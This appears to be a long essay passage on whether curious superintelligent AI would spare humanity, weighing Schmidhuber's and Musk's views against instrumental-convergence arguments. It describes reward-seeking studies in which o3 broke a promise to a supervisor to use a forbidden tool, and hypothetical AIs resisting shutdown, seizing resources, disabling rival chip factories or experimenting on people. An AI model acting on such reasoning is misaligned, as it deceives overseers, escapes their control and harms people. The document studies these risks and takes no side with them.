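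### Curiosity as a final goal and as a means

An AI with almost any goal has some use for information. Suppose an AI wants energy and has to choose between two sites for a power plant. The first will yield 100 units. The second is equally likely to yield 60 or 180, an average of 120, so the AI would choose the second. If a survey could first reveal the second site's true yield, the AI could build there if the yield is 180 and use the first site otherwise, for an average of 140. The survey would therefore add 20 units on average, so the AI would run it if it used 5 units of energy but not if it used 25.

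This AI is curious only as a means to choosing a site. Once it knows which site is better, it has no reason to keep studying the geology of the other one, even if there is much left to learn. An AI with curiosity as a final goal would keep studying the rocks as long as its model kept improving, whether or not the results affected any decision.

An AI that values knowledge for its own sake can be hard to tell apart from one that seeks knowledge as a means to something else, because nobody knows which discoveries will turn out to be useful. Mathematicians studied prime numbers for centuries before cryptographers needed them. A sensible AI that wanted only energy might therefore set aside a tenth of its resources for open-ended research, and from outside it would look a lot like Schmidhuber's artificial scientist. But unlike a truly curious AI, it would cut back this research when it no longer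 expected new knowledge to bring in more energy.

Training might turn curiosity that serves other goals into curiosity for its own sake. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* makes a similar argument about AIs that aim at whatever leads training to favor them. An AI that does this only to serve a long-term goal of its own needs an extra step of reasoning to check whether doing what training favors is still the best plan. If the answer is always yes during training, the step never changes the AI's behavior and may disappear, leaving an AI that seeks fitness for its own sake. Curiosity could develop the same way, as it may have in humans. If investigating things nearly always helped in training, an AI might never need to ask whether a question was worth answering, and could end up with a plain desire to know.

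In my power plant example, though, the check makes a difference because some surveys cost more than they bring in. The same is true of tasks with deadlines and budgets. An AI trained on many such tasks would find the check useful and would be more likely to keep it.

### What training by prediction leaves in a model

The leading AI models of 2026 learned differently from Schmidhuber's babies, at least at first. Vedder recounts in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* that from 2019 to 2023, researchers scaled up language models and trained them on ever more text from the internet, always to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Nearly every new web page contained something novel, so the models could not simply memorize. Later, laboratories selected the text more carefully and added reinforcement learning in environments they had designed.

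Predicting text is closely related to compressing it. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of one in 1,000, an efficient code needs about ten bits to record that token. If training raises the probability to one half, the code needs only one bit, a saving of about nine. Schmidhuber's reward formula measures a similar saving, but it also counts the size of the model.

In Schmidhuber's agent, the saving rewards the controller, which chooses what to observe next. In training by prediction, by contrast, an algorithm uses the error to adjust the model's connections, and the model does not choose what it reads next. Even if a model wanted more compressible text, this would not change the text it received, so there would be no reason to expect training to strengthen that desire. In Vedder's history, the researchers were the ones who looked for novelty.

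In 2024, Schmidhuber described the same effect as a by-product of learning to predict. He said that a network shown many faces develops internal units for a typical face and then needs to encode only how each new face differs from it.

Language models can still act curious. Curious people wrote much of the text that models learn from, and a model that predicts their writing well can also write like them. Whether that habit becomes a goal depends on later training.

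### Adding a reward for curiosity

Some researchers have deliberately added curiosity to that later stage. In *CDE* (2025), Dai, Song and colleagues trained language models on mathematics problems with checkable answers and added two bonuses to the usual reward for correct answers. One bonus rises with perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to its own answer. The other rises when several estimates of the answer's likely score disagree, which tends to happen in unfamiliar cases. The bonuses raised scores by about three points on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition.

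That modestly supports the view that curiosity makes AIs more capable. But the first bonus resembles Schmidhuber's 1990 reward for prediction error more than compression progress, and the researchers used both bonuses as a means of getting more correct answers.

Rewarding an AI for curiosity doesn't guarantee that it will become curious. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which an agent received a reward for collecting a coin in a video game but learned to run to the right instead. A model rewarded for novelty might likewise learn a few tricks that usually earn the reward, such as phrasing its answers oddly.

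Letting a model set its own reward doesn't reliably produce curiosity either. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) had a small language model, Qwen3.5-2B, score its own answers from 0 to 9, then trained it on those scores. Most of the 2,400 prompts were about the model itself or were moral dilemmas. The 60 runs began with the same model and prompts, but all ended somewhat differently. Some models professed bliss or love of the universe, one type sounded like a Party loyalist, and others produced strings of hyphenated nonsense or praised their own answers as complete and worth full marks. Zhong calls it a toy project, and a model this small can't show what a superintelligence would choose, but the experiment does directly test what happens when an AI controls its own reward.

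### Which traits reinforcement learning spreads

In a common form of reinforcement learning for language models, the model writes several answers to each prompt, an automated grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. This also reinforces whatever habits of thought went into those answers.

A trait can spread during training without being rewarded itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows this in a toy model with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. The reward depended only on a hidden measure of each action's quality. A separate trait had no effect on the reward, but it became more common when better actions tended to have it and less common when worse actions did. Curiosity could spread this way if curious answers tended to be better.

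How fast a habit spreads also depends on how common it already is. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the logarithm of a behavior's weight grows with each training batch in proportion to π × Ā, where π is the share of answers that show the behavior and Ā is how much better than average those answers score. Suppose curious digressions appear in 2 percent of answers and have an advantage of 0.5, while guessing what the grader wants appears in 40 percent and has an advantage of 0.1. The products are 0.01 and 0.04, so the guessing initially grows four times as fast, even though answers with digressions score higher on average.

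Variety in training also matters. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to compare reward-seeking, which means reasoning about what will earn a high score, with habits that work in particular environments. Reward-seeking is useful in all of the environments, so sufficiently varied training can make it dominant even if it is rare at the start. The rarer it is, the more variety this takes. In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues published Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, which gives a more general framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Such measurements would let researchers test arguments about how traits spread, which so far are mostly qualitative.

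Curiosity, like reward-seeking, can apply across environments, but it increases reward only where there is something useful to learn and enough time to use it. A reward-seeking model can explore in those environments and not in others. If it identifies them accurately, it should score at least as high as a curious model in every environment, so training would do little to favor the curious one.

Højmark and colleagues looked for reward-seeking in a real training run. A model whose goal is to please its grader behaves the same as one whose goal is to help its users, as long as the grader rewards helpfulness. To distinguish the two, the researchers changed the models' beliefs about what graders and users preferred. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from four stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training, and trained copies on thousands of invented documents. One set of documents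 described a grader that preferred one style of code and users who preferred the opposite, and the other set reversed these preferences. If the copies trained on each set used the style that the grader in that set preferred, the model was following the grader.

Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones, though the increase was uncertain on some tests. There was little change in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and company leadership.

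The researchers then tested a conflict involving honesty. A model promised a supervisor not to use a certain tool but could finish its task only by using it. A late version broke the promise 87 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finished tasks, and 9 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. An early version broke it 40 and 24 percent of the time, respectively.

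The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning, and did not find it. The experiments on o3 also measured only responses to graders and other authorities, so they can't show whether the model became more curious too.

They also can't show whether o3 wanted approval as a final goal or as a means to something else, a distinction that matters a great deal for Schmidhuber's forecast. An AI that sought approval as a means would stop seeking it once graders lost their power over it, and would then pursue what it had wanted before. If an AI sought approval for its own sake, that desire would give it no reason to move to the asteroid belt, where no one would grade it. Højmark and colleagues suggest that, in the extreme case, such an AI might try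 to seize control of the reward process itself.

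## Whether a curious AI would find humans interesting, and whether that would protect them

Schmidhuber expects curious superintelligences to study people closely at first, then lose interest and leave, which he presents as good news for humans. Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI in 2023, also finds curiosity reassuring, but he expects the interest to last. He thinks a sufficiently curious AI would keep humanity going because it would want to see what people do next.

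### Musk's argument

Musk explained the idea in a live audio discussion on Twitter in July 2023. Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying that "to a superintelligence, humanity is much more interesting than not humanity." He added that all the planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system put together are probably less interesting than people. *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Scott Alexander, Astral Codex Ten, 2023) quotes remarks in which Musk said he preferred this plan to programming an AI with morality, because somebody would have to decide whose morality to use.

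Musk gave a fuller version of this argument in February 2026 to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. xAI's mission is to understand the universe, and Musk said that any AI with this goal would want to see how humanity develops. He argued that the AI would gain only a tiny number of extra robots by killing everyone, and would "lose the information associated with humanity." Patel replied that people might be more interesting than rocks but less interesting than whatever the AI could turn them into. Musk answered that many copies of the same robot wouldn't be very interesting.

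Under Schmidhuber's reward formula, Musk is right about identical robots. Once an agent has a full record of one robot, it needs only a few bits to record that another is identical, so the second offers no compression progress. But an AI could build robots that differ from one another. Patel suggested a million varieties, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar objection in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*. Mowshowitz adds that being more interesting than rocks isn't enough to protect humans, because an AI that maximizes something will compare keeping them with everything else it could do with the same resources.

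Musk's later statements are not all consistent. Kuai Keji's *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026) reports that he recorded an interview with the biographer Walter Isaacson in August 2026, which aired in October. According to the Chinese translation in TMTPost's *马斯克最新访谈*, he told Isaacson that a curious AI would want to help humanity along to see what it becomes. He also said that an AI vastly smarter than people probably wouldn't care about them, and might leave them alone much as people leave chimpanzees in the jungle. That comparison is close to Schmidhuber's forecast.

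According to Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), Musk suggested in a December 1 interview with Tablet magazine that an AI's goal could be to maximize the freedom of action of humanity as a whole. An AI with that goal would have a reason to look after people even if it found them uninteresting, so this proposal does not depend on curiosity.

Musk also does not present curiosity as a guarantee. "These things are only probabilities," he told Patel. In *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), a July interview with the Economist, he said the risk from AI and robots was "not zero" and that humans were unlikely to be in control in ten years.

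### Interest in one's own kind

Schmidhuber told BCG that AIs would lose interest in people because beings pay attention to those who share their goals, a reason that has nothing to do with learning. In The Hindu, he called love and war the extremes of collaboration and competition.

This kind of attention lasts as long as the other party can help or get in the way. A chess champion keeps watching a rival whose style she has known for years, because the rival could still beat her. If she cared only about compression progress, she would lose interest once she could predict the rival's moves, and might start studying beetles instead, even though she shares no goals with them.

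The two accounts differ most over an AI's exact copy. On the similarity account, nothing should interest the AI more, because a copy with the same goals could be an ideal partner or a dangerous competitor. On the other account, the copy should hardly interest the AI, because there is almost nothing left to learn. The AI can work out the copy's behavior from its own program and a record of what the copy observed.

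AIs that cared only about compression progress would therefore pay most attention to one another only if they differed a lot. In Scientific American, Schmidhuber predicts an "incredibly diverse variety" of AIs. But many of them may then have few goals in common, which weakens the argument from similarity.

His argument also fails to distinguish being alike from wanting the same things. Farmers and locusts are not alike, but both want the crop, so farmers give locusts a great deal of attention. Chimpanzees compete with people for very little, but researchers infected them with hepatitis because their bodies respond much as human bodies do. Neither kind of interest helped the animals. A superintelligence could take either kind of interest in people, whom it might see as rivals for electricity or as the best available example of how intelligence evolves.

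### How much an AI could learn from people

On the learning account, people stay interesting for as long as an AI can keep finding shorter descriptions of what they do. The amount of data they produce is a poor guide to how long that would last. Suppose 8 billion people each say 15,000 words a day, and an AI that already knows their languages needs ten bits to record each word. One day of human speech would then take up 150 terabytes. But many of those bits would record accidents that no theory could have predicted, such as who happened to meet whom, and the AI would get no more reward from them than from television static.

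General laws of human behavior are worth far more to the AI, because each applies to everyone. If a better theory of conversation lowered the average from 10 bits a word to 9.9, it would save 12 trillion bits for every day of recorded speech. An AI with a long archive would go to a lot of trouble to find such a theory. But it might need only the archive to find it, and it would eventually run out of theories that made much difference.

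When predicting individuals, the AI might settle for a rough sketch of most people, because the reward formula counts the size of the model as well as its mistakes. Somebody who talks at this rate for 70 years says about 380 million words, which take 3.8 billion bits to record. A human cortex has more than 100,000 billion connections, so a description of that person's cortex, at only one bit per connection, would be about 26,000 times as long as the record. If the record also covered gestures and movements, it would justify a more detailed model, but the AI might still get bored with most people long before it knew everything about them.

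Musk's argument is stronger for things people haven't done yet. A new style of music or a new religion might contain patterns the AI had never seen, and people would interest it as long as they kept surprising it in ways it could learn to explain. Nobody knows whether a superintelligence would ever run out of such surprises. It might, because human brains change slowly, and once AIs do most of the science, people will rarely discover anything new to them. But people have never lived alongside superintelligences, so human history may become stranger over the next few centuries.

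A curious AI would learn less from lifeless space than its size suggests. Most craters on Mars formed in the same few ways, so studying the ten-thousandth would reveal new details but hardly any new laws. Musk is probably right that Mars would bore an AI sooner than Earth would. But space also contains neutron stars and black holes, where an AI could test physics that it can't test on Earth, and one new law of physics could shorten its records of many other things.

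An AI could also make new things to study. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI make this point in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that even an AI that found humans interesting would have far more interesting uses for the matter and energy humans are made of and use. It might build other minds to study, and they think that for almost any set of values, the most fascinating minds would not be human. They don't prove this, but it is plausible, because humans are only one kind of mind and the AI could choose among all the kinds it knew how to build.

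### What an interested AI might do

Even an AI with a lasting interest in people might not treat them well. Alexander points out that plenty of scientists find fruit flies fascinating, which "rarely ends well for the fruit flies." Fortune compared Musk's plan to a 1967 short story in which a supercomputer kills all but five people, whom it keeps alive to torture.

A curious AI could harm people without being cruel, because experiments can answer questions that observation can't. Suppose it wants to know whether food shortages cause revolts. Past shortages often came with wars or bad governments, so the historical record may not answer the question. The AI could wait a few centuries for enough new cases, or it could cut off food to ten randomly chosen cities. It could study other things while it waited, but nothing in the reward formula gives it a reason to spare the cities.

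Alexander imagines an AI that lets half of humanity flourish and makes the other half suffer as a control group. If an AI did study human happiness, it would learn what it wanted to know and move on. He compares this to scientists who built colonies of contented rats, saw what happened, and went back to testing how long rats struggle before they drown.

The AI might also keep far fewer people. A random sample of 10,000 can estimate what share of humanity has some trait to within about one percentage point. Sampling a million people, a hundred times as many, would only narrow that margin to about a tenth of a point. An AI interested in general laws would therefore have little use for 8 billion people. It would need larger groups to study cities or markets, but even then it might learn more from several small societies under different conditions than from one large one.

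An AI that found humans interesting might not need living ones. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI that values humans as relics of its own history might preserve their brains or store a digital record of how their atoms were arranged. It might occasionally run emulations (working copies of human minds in software) in a controlled setting.

Alexander predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, destroy the originals as an inconvenience, and use the scans mostly for crude simulations. He doesn't know whether the simulated people would be conscious, and thinks the AI wouldn't care. Schmidhuber told The Hindu that keeping a person alive takes much more power than the 30 watts of a human brain. He was making fun of *The Matrix*, a film in which machines live off human energy, but the same fact might lead a curious AI that wants to save energy to prefer simulations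 to living people.

Some kinds of curiosity would be more dangerous to humans than others. Mowshowitz observes that if an AI wants to know where humanity will go, the easiest answer to find is "nowhere," which the AI could make true by wiping humanity out. Alexander imagines an AI that empties the solar system because it wants to know the position of every atom there. Schmidhuber's formula avoids this danger, because an empty solar system would give the agent no new data that it could learn to compress. But the formula would still allow the agent to experiment on humans, or to keep only a small sample or scans of them.

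In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI that cared about truth above everything else would be lethal, because "happy, healthy, free humans" are not an efficient way to produce truths. This is a good objection to making curiosity an AI's only goal, but it has less force against a curious AI that also cares about people, though then it would be mainly the AI's care that protected them. Alexander, who admires Musk's idea, likewise thinks that understanding the universe would be a fine goal for an AI but can't be the whole plan for making it safe. He would rather start with an AI that follows orders, because if Musk told it to be curious and it began vivisecting people, he could still tell it to stop.

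### Why a curious AI might keep people anyway

A good reply to these objections is that a learner should be reluctant to destroy something it can't replace. Humanity is the product of billions of years of evolution and thousands of years of history, and an AI that wiped it out could never go back to check something it had missed.

Recordings couldn't fully replace living people. An archive of everything people ever said might contain nothing about their hormones, and the AI couldn't ask it new questions. A simulation based on the AI's theory of people would repeat the theory's mistakes. If the theory had missed something about grief, the simulated people would grieve wrongly, and the AI would need real people to find out. Detailed brain scans are a stronger objection, since an AI could copy a brain without understanding it. But it would still have to compare the copies with living people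 to learn whether the scans had left anything out.

The AI could have reason to spare humans even if it doubted that it would learn much more from them. Suppose it thinks there is a 1 percent chance that living people could still teach it a billion bits that it could get no other way, and that leaving them alone means giving up a million bits from other research. It would lose 10 million bits on average by destroying them, so it keeps them. It would stop only if it thought the chance was below 0.1 percent.

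People could therefore be safe for some time after the AI stopped studying them. This gives an AI a reason to leave people alone once its attention has moved elsewhere, which Schmidhuber's forecast lacks. The reason also applies to AIs that want knowledge only as a means. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would most likely calculate the value of new information rather than feel curious. They expect it to look into minor anomalies anyway, because experience would have taught it that this is sometimes useful. An AI that reasons this way could also see a reason to keep something irreplaceable.

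An AI's curiosity could even protect some people from experiments. An AI that wants to know how human societies develop on their own needs at least one that it hasn't interfered with, so it might leave a large population alone. Those people would be free to live as they liked, which is close to what Musk hopes for. But the AI would also have a reason not to help them in an epidemic, because helping would spoil the data.

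Curiosity gives the AI a reason to preserve humanity as a source of information, but it could lose most individuals without losing much of that information. It might keep a few isolated societies and use the rest of the planet for something else. If there are many AIs, as Schmidhuber expects, one that has finished learning from people might destroy them while others are still learning, unless the others can stop it.

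### How long the protection would last

Scientific value protects people only while the AI expects to gain more by keeping them than by using their resources for something else. Suppose that what it can still learn from people is at first worth 1,000 times as much as the best alternative, and that this value halves every 50 years. The alternative becomes worth more after about 500 years. If people start out a million times as valuable as the alternative, the protection lasts about 1,000 years, so a thousandfold increase in their initial value adds only about 500 years.

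These numbers are only an illustration, and a superintelligence might learn much faster. If the value halved every five years, the two periods would be 50 and 100 years. But some studies depend on how fast people age, however quickly the AI thinks. Following three generations from birth to adulthood takes about 75 years. An AI that insisted on studying living people would probably need them for decades at least. If it trusted its emulations instead, it might stop needing people once it had scanned enough brains.

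All of these periods are short compared with the few hundred thousand years that Schmidhuber allows for settling the galaxy. The protection would last that long only if the value of humans to the AI stopped falling. This could happen if human culture kept producing new patterns at a steady rate, and if those patterns were always worth more to the AI than the next best use of Earth. Musk's plan works only if both conditions hold indefinitely.

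An AI that wants knowledge only as a means could abruptly stop exploring. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, gives the example of a superintelligence that has a billion galaxies and wants to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake. It might use its first million years and one galaxy to try every plausible recipe. Once further experiments were unlikely to produce a noticeably better cake, it would stop experimenting and turn the remaining galaxies into copies of the best one.

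## Why an AI with no interest in humans might still take what they need

An AI that has learned all it wants from people, and doesn't care about them for any other reason, wants neither to hurt them nor to avoid hurting them. If it wants to build a power plant and one possible site has a city on it, it will compare only the resources needed to build at each site and the power each would produce.

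This is the central objection to Schmidhuber's forecast, and it is older than most of his public statements on the subject.

### From a chess robot to a general thesis

*The Basic AI Drives* (2007), by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, argues that an AI with a harmless goal can still do harm. In a March 2008 talk on the paper, transcribed in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play if it's turned off, so it will try to stop anyone from unplugging it. It will also break into other machines to copy itself, and it will acquire space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do work), because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more of these. Its goal gives it no reason to avoid hurting anyone, and Omohundro compared it to a human sociopath obsessed with chess.

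The best-known version of the argument comes from Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He imagines an AI with manufacturing so advanced that it could rearrange all the matter in the solar system, and so would not need robot armies or blackmail. This AI neither hates nor loves people, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else."

An AI that was short of atoms would gain almost nothing from human bodies. All the people on Earth together weigh about 500 million tonnes, less than a ten-trillionth of the planet's mass. An AI would do far more damage by taking what people live on, such as land, water and sunlight.

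In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom developed the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals share some instrumental goals. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. An AI that wanted only to calculate digits of π would often have reason to pursue all of these, and to get rid of anything that threatened it. He notes that humans might be threats and "certainly constitute physical resources."

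In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom drew the stronger conclusion that "the default outcome of the creation of machine superintelligence is existential catastrophe" (quoted in the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence*).

### A model with one region the agent doesn't care about

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) put these arguments into a mathematical model, partly to find out when a powerful agent would leave alone a part of the world it doesn't care about.

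The model divides the world into regions. Each region has a state, which represents everything happening there, and at each step the agent chooses one action for each region. Some actions require resources and some produce them, and the agent can use resources gained in one region in any other. Resources can include technology as well as matter and energy. The model can represent space travel by making certain regions inaccessible until the agent has gathered the resources for the trip.

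The agent scores each region by its final state and chooses the plan with the highest total:

U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Here sᵢ is the final state of region i, and Uᵢ is the agent's score for it. The agent is indifferent to a region if it gives that region the same score in every state. If people live in region h and the agent is indifferent to it, the agent's score for h will be the same whether h is left intact or destroyed. The agent's actions there can affect the total only through the resources they bring in.

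Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for a region a "cheap lunch" if it may need some resources at first but later returns them all and produces extra. Solar panels, for example, take energy to make but later return more. Their first theorem is that if region h has a cheap lunch that uses only resources the agent's best plan leaves spare, then at least one of the best plans takes resources from h. This is a weak result, because leaving h alone might be just as good. But if the resources from h would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, then every best plan takes them.

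In the paper's toy example, the Bit Universe, each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which gives it one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into an X. It can also spend one unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible in every region except h.

Suppose people live in a region h of four bits, and space has two more regions of four bits each, all starting as 0. If the agent leaves people alone, it has to burn four bits in space to change the other four, for a score of 4. If it burns the four bits in h first, it can use that energy to change four bits in space, then burn two of the remaining four to change the last two, for a score of 6.

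Now suppose space has 200 regions, with 800 bits in total. The agent can score 400 if it leaves people alone and 402 if it also burns the four bits in their region. The human region now adds only half a percent to the score, but the best plan still burns all four bits there.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to answer Frank Tipler, who wrote in 2015 that resources are so abundant that powerful AIs would leave humanity alone. Schmidhuber's forecast has the same weakness, because abundant resources in space give an AI a reason to go there without giving it a reason to leave Earth's behind. People would be safer if Earth's resources took a lot of energy to collect. The agent in the example would leave the four bits in h alone if it had to use five units of energy to get them.

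Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that Earth's resources would be so hard to obtain. They estimate that a square meter of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and that the plants and animals on it contain about 100 million joules of chemical energy on average. Burning all life on Earth would therefore yield only about as much energy as ten days of sunlight. An AI seeking energy would mostly want the land where living things grow, because of the sunlight it receives.

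The theorems prove less than the Bit Universe suggests. They show only that the agent will do something in h that produces new resources, which could mean taking everything, putting one solar panel in a desert, or trading with the people who live there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect the agent to trade only while it gains more by trading than by force. They think trade would gain it more only if the AI were not much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

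Some of the model's assumptions are also unrealistic. The agent knows the results of all its actions, and it stands outside the world it acts on. The regions are independent except for the resources that the agent moves between them. Without this last assumption, the outlook for humans is worse, because an AI could leave Earth untouched and still block its sunlight with collectors closer to the Sun.

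### Why curiosity would need resources

The model applies to any goal that more resources would help achieve, and curiosity seems to be such a goal. With a more powerful computer, the agent can search for shorter descriptions of what it has already observed, and new telescopes and laboratories give it data it has never seen. Schmidhuber's agent also keeps all its raw data, so it needs more and more storage.

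Even an AI with very narrow interests could use a lot of resources. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence that cared only about its home planet would have reason to collect resources from the rest of the universe, because it could use them to protect the planet and work out better ways to use it. An AI that was curious only about beetles might likewise turn other planets into computers to find a slightly shorter description of beetles.

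The extra computers might not help much, though. Suppose an AI looks for theories by trying every program up to a certain length. Each additional bit of length doubles the number of programs, so a thousand times as much computing power lets the AI search programs only about ten bits longer. A superintelligence would search more cleverly, but each extra computer might still help much less than the one before. So a curious AI might stop growing at some point.

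Bostrom rejects this kind of reply. Once an AI can build a probe that copies itself, expanding further takes it very little effort and may be worthwhile even for tiny gains. His example is an AI that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check the count again and again, until it had a better use for them. For a curious AI, the main drawback of growing is that it learns less while it builds, and this drawback shrinks as discoveries get rarer.

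Diminishing returns would also do little to protect Earth. An AI built on Earth would find resources there early, when each addition still helped a lot. Even if it stopped growing a thousand years later, that might be too late for the people who had been using those resources.

A curious AI would have no reason to grow if it had found the shortest possible description of everything it could ever observe. Its reward for further learning would then be zero, and only the weaker of the two theorems would apply. But no general method can prove that a description is the shortest, so the AI would rarely be certain that it had finished. If it thought continuing to grow had a one-in-a-million chance of saving another billion bits, growing would save 1,000 bits on average.

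Designers could try to build an AI that stops once it has learned a certain amount. Benson-Tilsen and Soares mention this approach, called satisficing, in which an agent accepts any plan that is good enough. They aren't sure it would be safe, because one good-enough plan is to build a second AI that never stops.

### Whether only beings with shared goals come into conflict

Schmidhuber also argues that AIs and people won't fight because only beings with shared goals come into conflict. He told The Hindu that "the worst enemy of a man is another man."

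Two agents come into conflict when they can't both have what they need, whatever they need it for. Suppose a farmer growing rice and a company cooling its computers each need 70 units of water a day from a river that supplies only 100. They will be 40 units short, even though neither has any interest in what the other is doing. Agents that share a goal, on the other hand, don't always conflict. If two doctors both want to eradicate malaria, neither loses anything if the other succeeds.

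Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, nearly reverses Schmidhuber's rule. He imagines friends ordering a pizza. They all want the same toppings, and if any of them suggested something else, the others would agree. Each friend has complete power over the order without taking any power from the rest. According to Tarsney, when agents want different things and aren't willing to defer to one another, one agent's power comes at least partly at the expense of the others'.

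Schmidhuber is right that similar beings have more to compete for. People compete with each other for jobs, partners and status, and a superintelligence might want none of these. But it would want energy, which people also need.

He may mean only that there would be no war, since a war requires two sides that can hurt each other. That could well be true, but humans could still lose what they need, just as frogs lose their marsh when a builder drains it.

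### People as obstacles

An indifferent AI would also have to consider what people might do to it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that the human power to shut down an AI threatens almost any goal the AI could have, because an early shutdown would leave the AI with less time to achieve it. By the paper's own account, this gives the AI a motive to oppose that power but does not establish how strong the motive would be, so it does not predict what the AI would do.

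The strength of an AI's incentive to guard against people depends partly on how far ahead it plans. Suppose it thinks there is a 0.1 percent chance each year that people will shut it down. The total risk is about 1 percent over ten years, but 63 percent over 1,000 years. Schmidhuber's curious agent doesn't discount future rewards, so the 1,000-year risk would matter a great deal to it.

An AI might not have to hurt anyone to protect itself. It could store copies of itself where people couldn't reach them, such as in the asteroid belt. In this respect, the motive of self-protection supports Schmidhuber's prediction that AIs will leave.

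But people who have built one superintelligence can probably build another, which might have different goals and compete with the first for the same asteroids. If AIs pay attention to their competitors, as Schmidhuber expects, they should also pay attention to anyone who can create new ones. An AI that planned to leave Earth would therefore have a reason to make sure first that nobody there could build a rival. It might destroy the factories that make advanced chips and guard against new ones, which would leave people alive but still subject to its interference.

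This motive would be weaker in a world that already had many superintelligences, where one more might not matter much. It would also change as an AI became more powerful. While the AI was weak, people could shut it down after a failed attack, so it would have reason to behave well. Once it controlled the resources of many star systems, a new superintelligence from Earth would be little threat. People would be in the most danger in between, when the AI could defeat them but still had something to fear from them.

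### The case against instrumental convergence

Several philosophers think instrumental convergence implies much less than Bostrom supposed. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that power could be useful for many goals even if most agents don't seek it. And even if most agents seek some power, they may not seek so much that humanity permanently loses control of its future. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and the welfare of others.

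An AI with slightly wrong goals, such as one that cares a little too much about whether people drink green tea, needn't be dangerous. In Thorstad's view, the argument for catastrophe requires an AI that gives far too little weight to human disempowerment, or one that values something else enough to outweigh everything people could lose.

He doubts that AIs trained on vast amounts of human writing will turn out this way. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumors to speed up the research, it refused and gave moral reasons. The refusal shows that the model understood what was wrong with the plan, but it is weaker evidence about what an AI would do. In the reward-seeking experiments on OpenAI's o3, the model often used a tool it had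 promised not to use.

Thorstad also criticizes a well-known 2021 theorem about power-seeking by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In a simplified version, an agent can either shut down permanently or enter a room with two states and stay in whichever it prefers. There are six ways to assign the values 1, 2 and 3 to shutdown and the two room states. In four of them, the best state is in the room, so most assignments favor avoiding shutdown.

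Thorstad replaces shutdown with "Dreamland," a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, from which the agent can never return. If Dreamland has eight states and the room still has two, the best state is in Dreamland for 80 percent of assignments. The same counting argument then implies that most agents would choose to count sheep forever. If they would, designers could make AIs safe by offering them a Dreamland. If they wouldn't, because the states in Dreamland are too similar to be worth choosing between, then the original count is weak evidence that agents would avoid shutdown.

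This criticism doesn't apply in the same way to the model of Benson-Tilsen and Soares, who don't count goals. They assume an agent that is indifferent to a region and could use what is there, then work out what it will do. Tarsney objects instead that their model depends on detailed assumptions about regions and how resources grow, so it can give only limited support to a thesis about a wide range of situations.

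Tarsney finds some truth in the thesis, but he proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. Suppose an agent faces four possible outcomes and has two options. It can rule out one outcome of its choice and make the other three equally likely, or it can raise the chance of one outcome to 50 percent and leave the others at about 17 percent each. An agent that dislikes only one outcome will rule it out, because the second option would leave about a 17 percent chance of it. An agent that likes only one outcome will choose the second option, because that outcome would then have a 50 percent chance instead of about 33. Someone who didn't know the agent's goals therefore couldn't predict which option it would choose.

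Tarsney makes an exception for agents with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome. Most agents would find such power tempting, unless getting it required great sacrifices or they expected to do very well without it. Where many powerful agents hold each other back, he thinks the thesis may have relatively little predictive value.

This partly supports Schmidhuber, who expects many competing AIs. But an AI with little power over other AIs could still have nearly absolute power over people. Competition also brings back the argument that selection favors AIs that take whatever they can.

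The critics' best argument gives no reason to think people would be safe from the AIs in Schmidhuber's forecast. Thorstad cares about things other than money, so he doesn't rob banks. If he didn't care about other people, fairness or the law, and was sure he could get away with it, only the effort would stop him. Thorstad's argument gives reason to hope that AIs won't be indifferent to people, but Schmidhuber predicts that they will be, and that people will be safe anyway.

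### The Medicare breach

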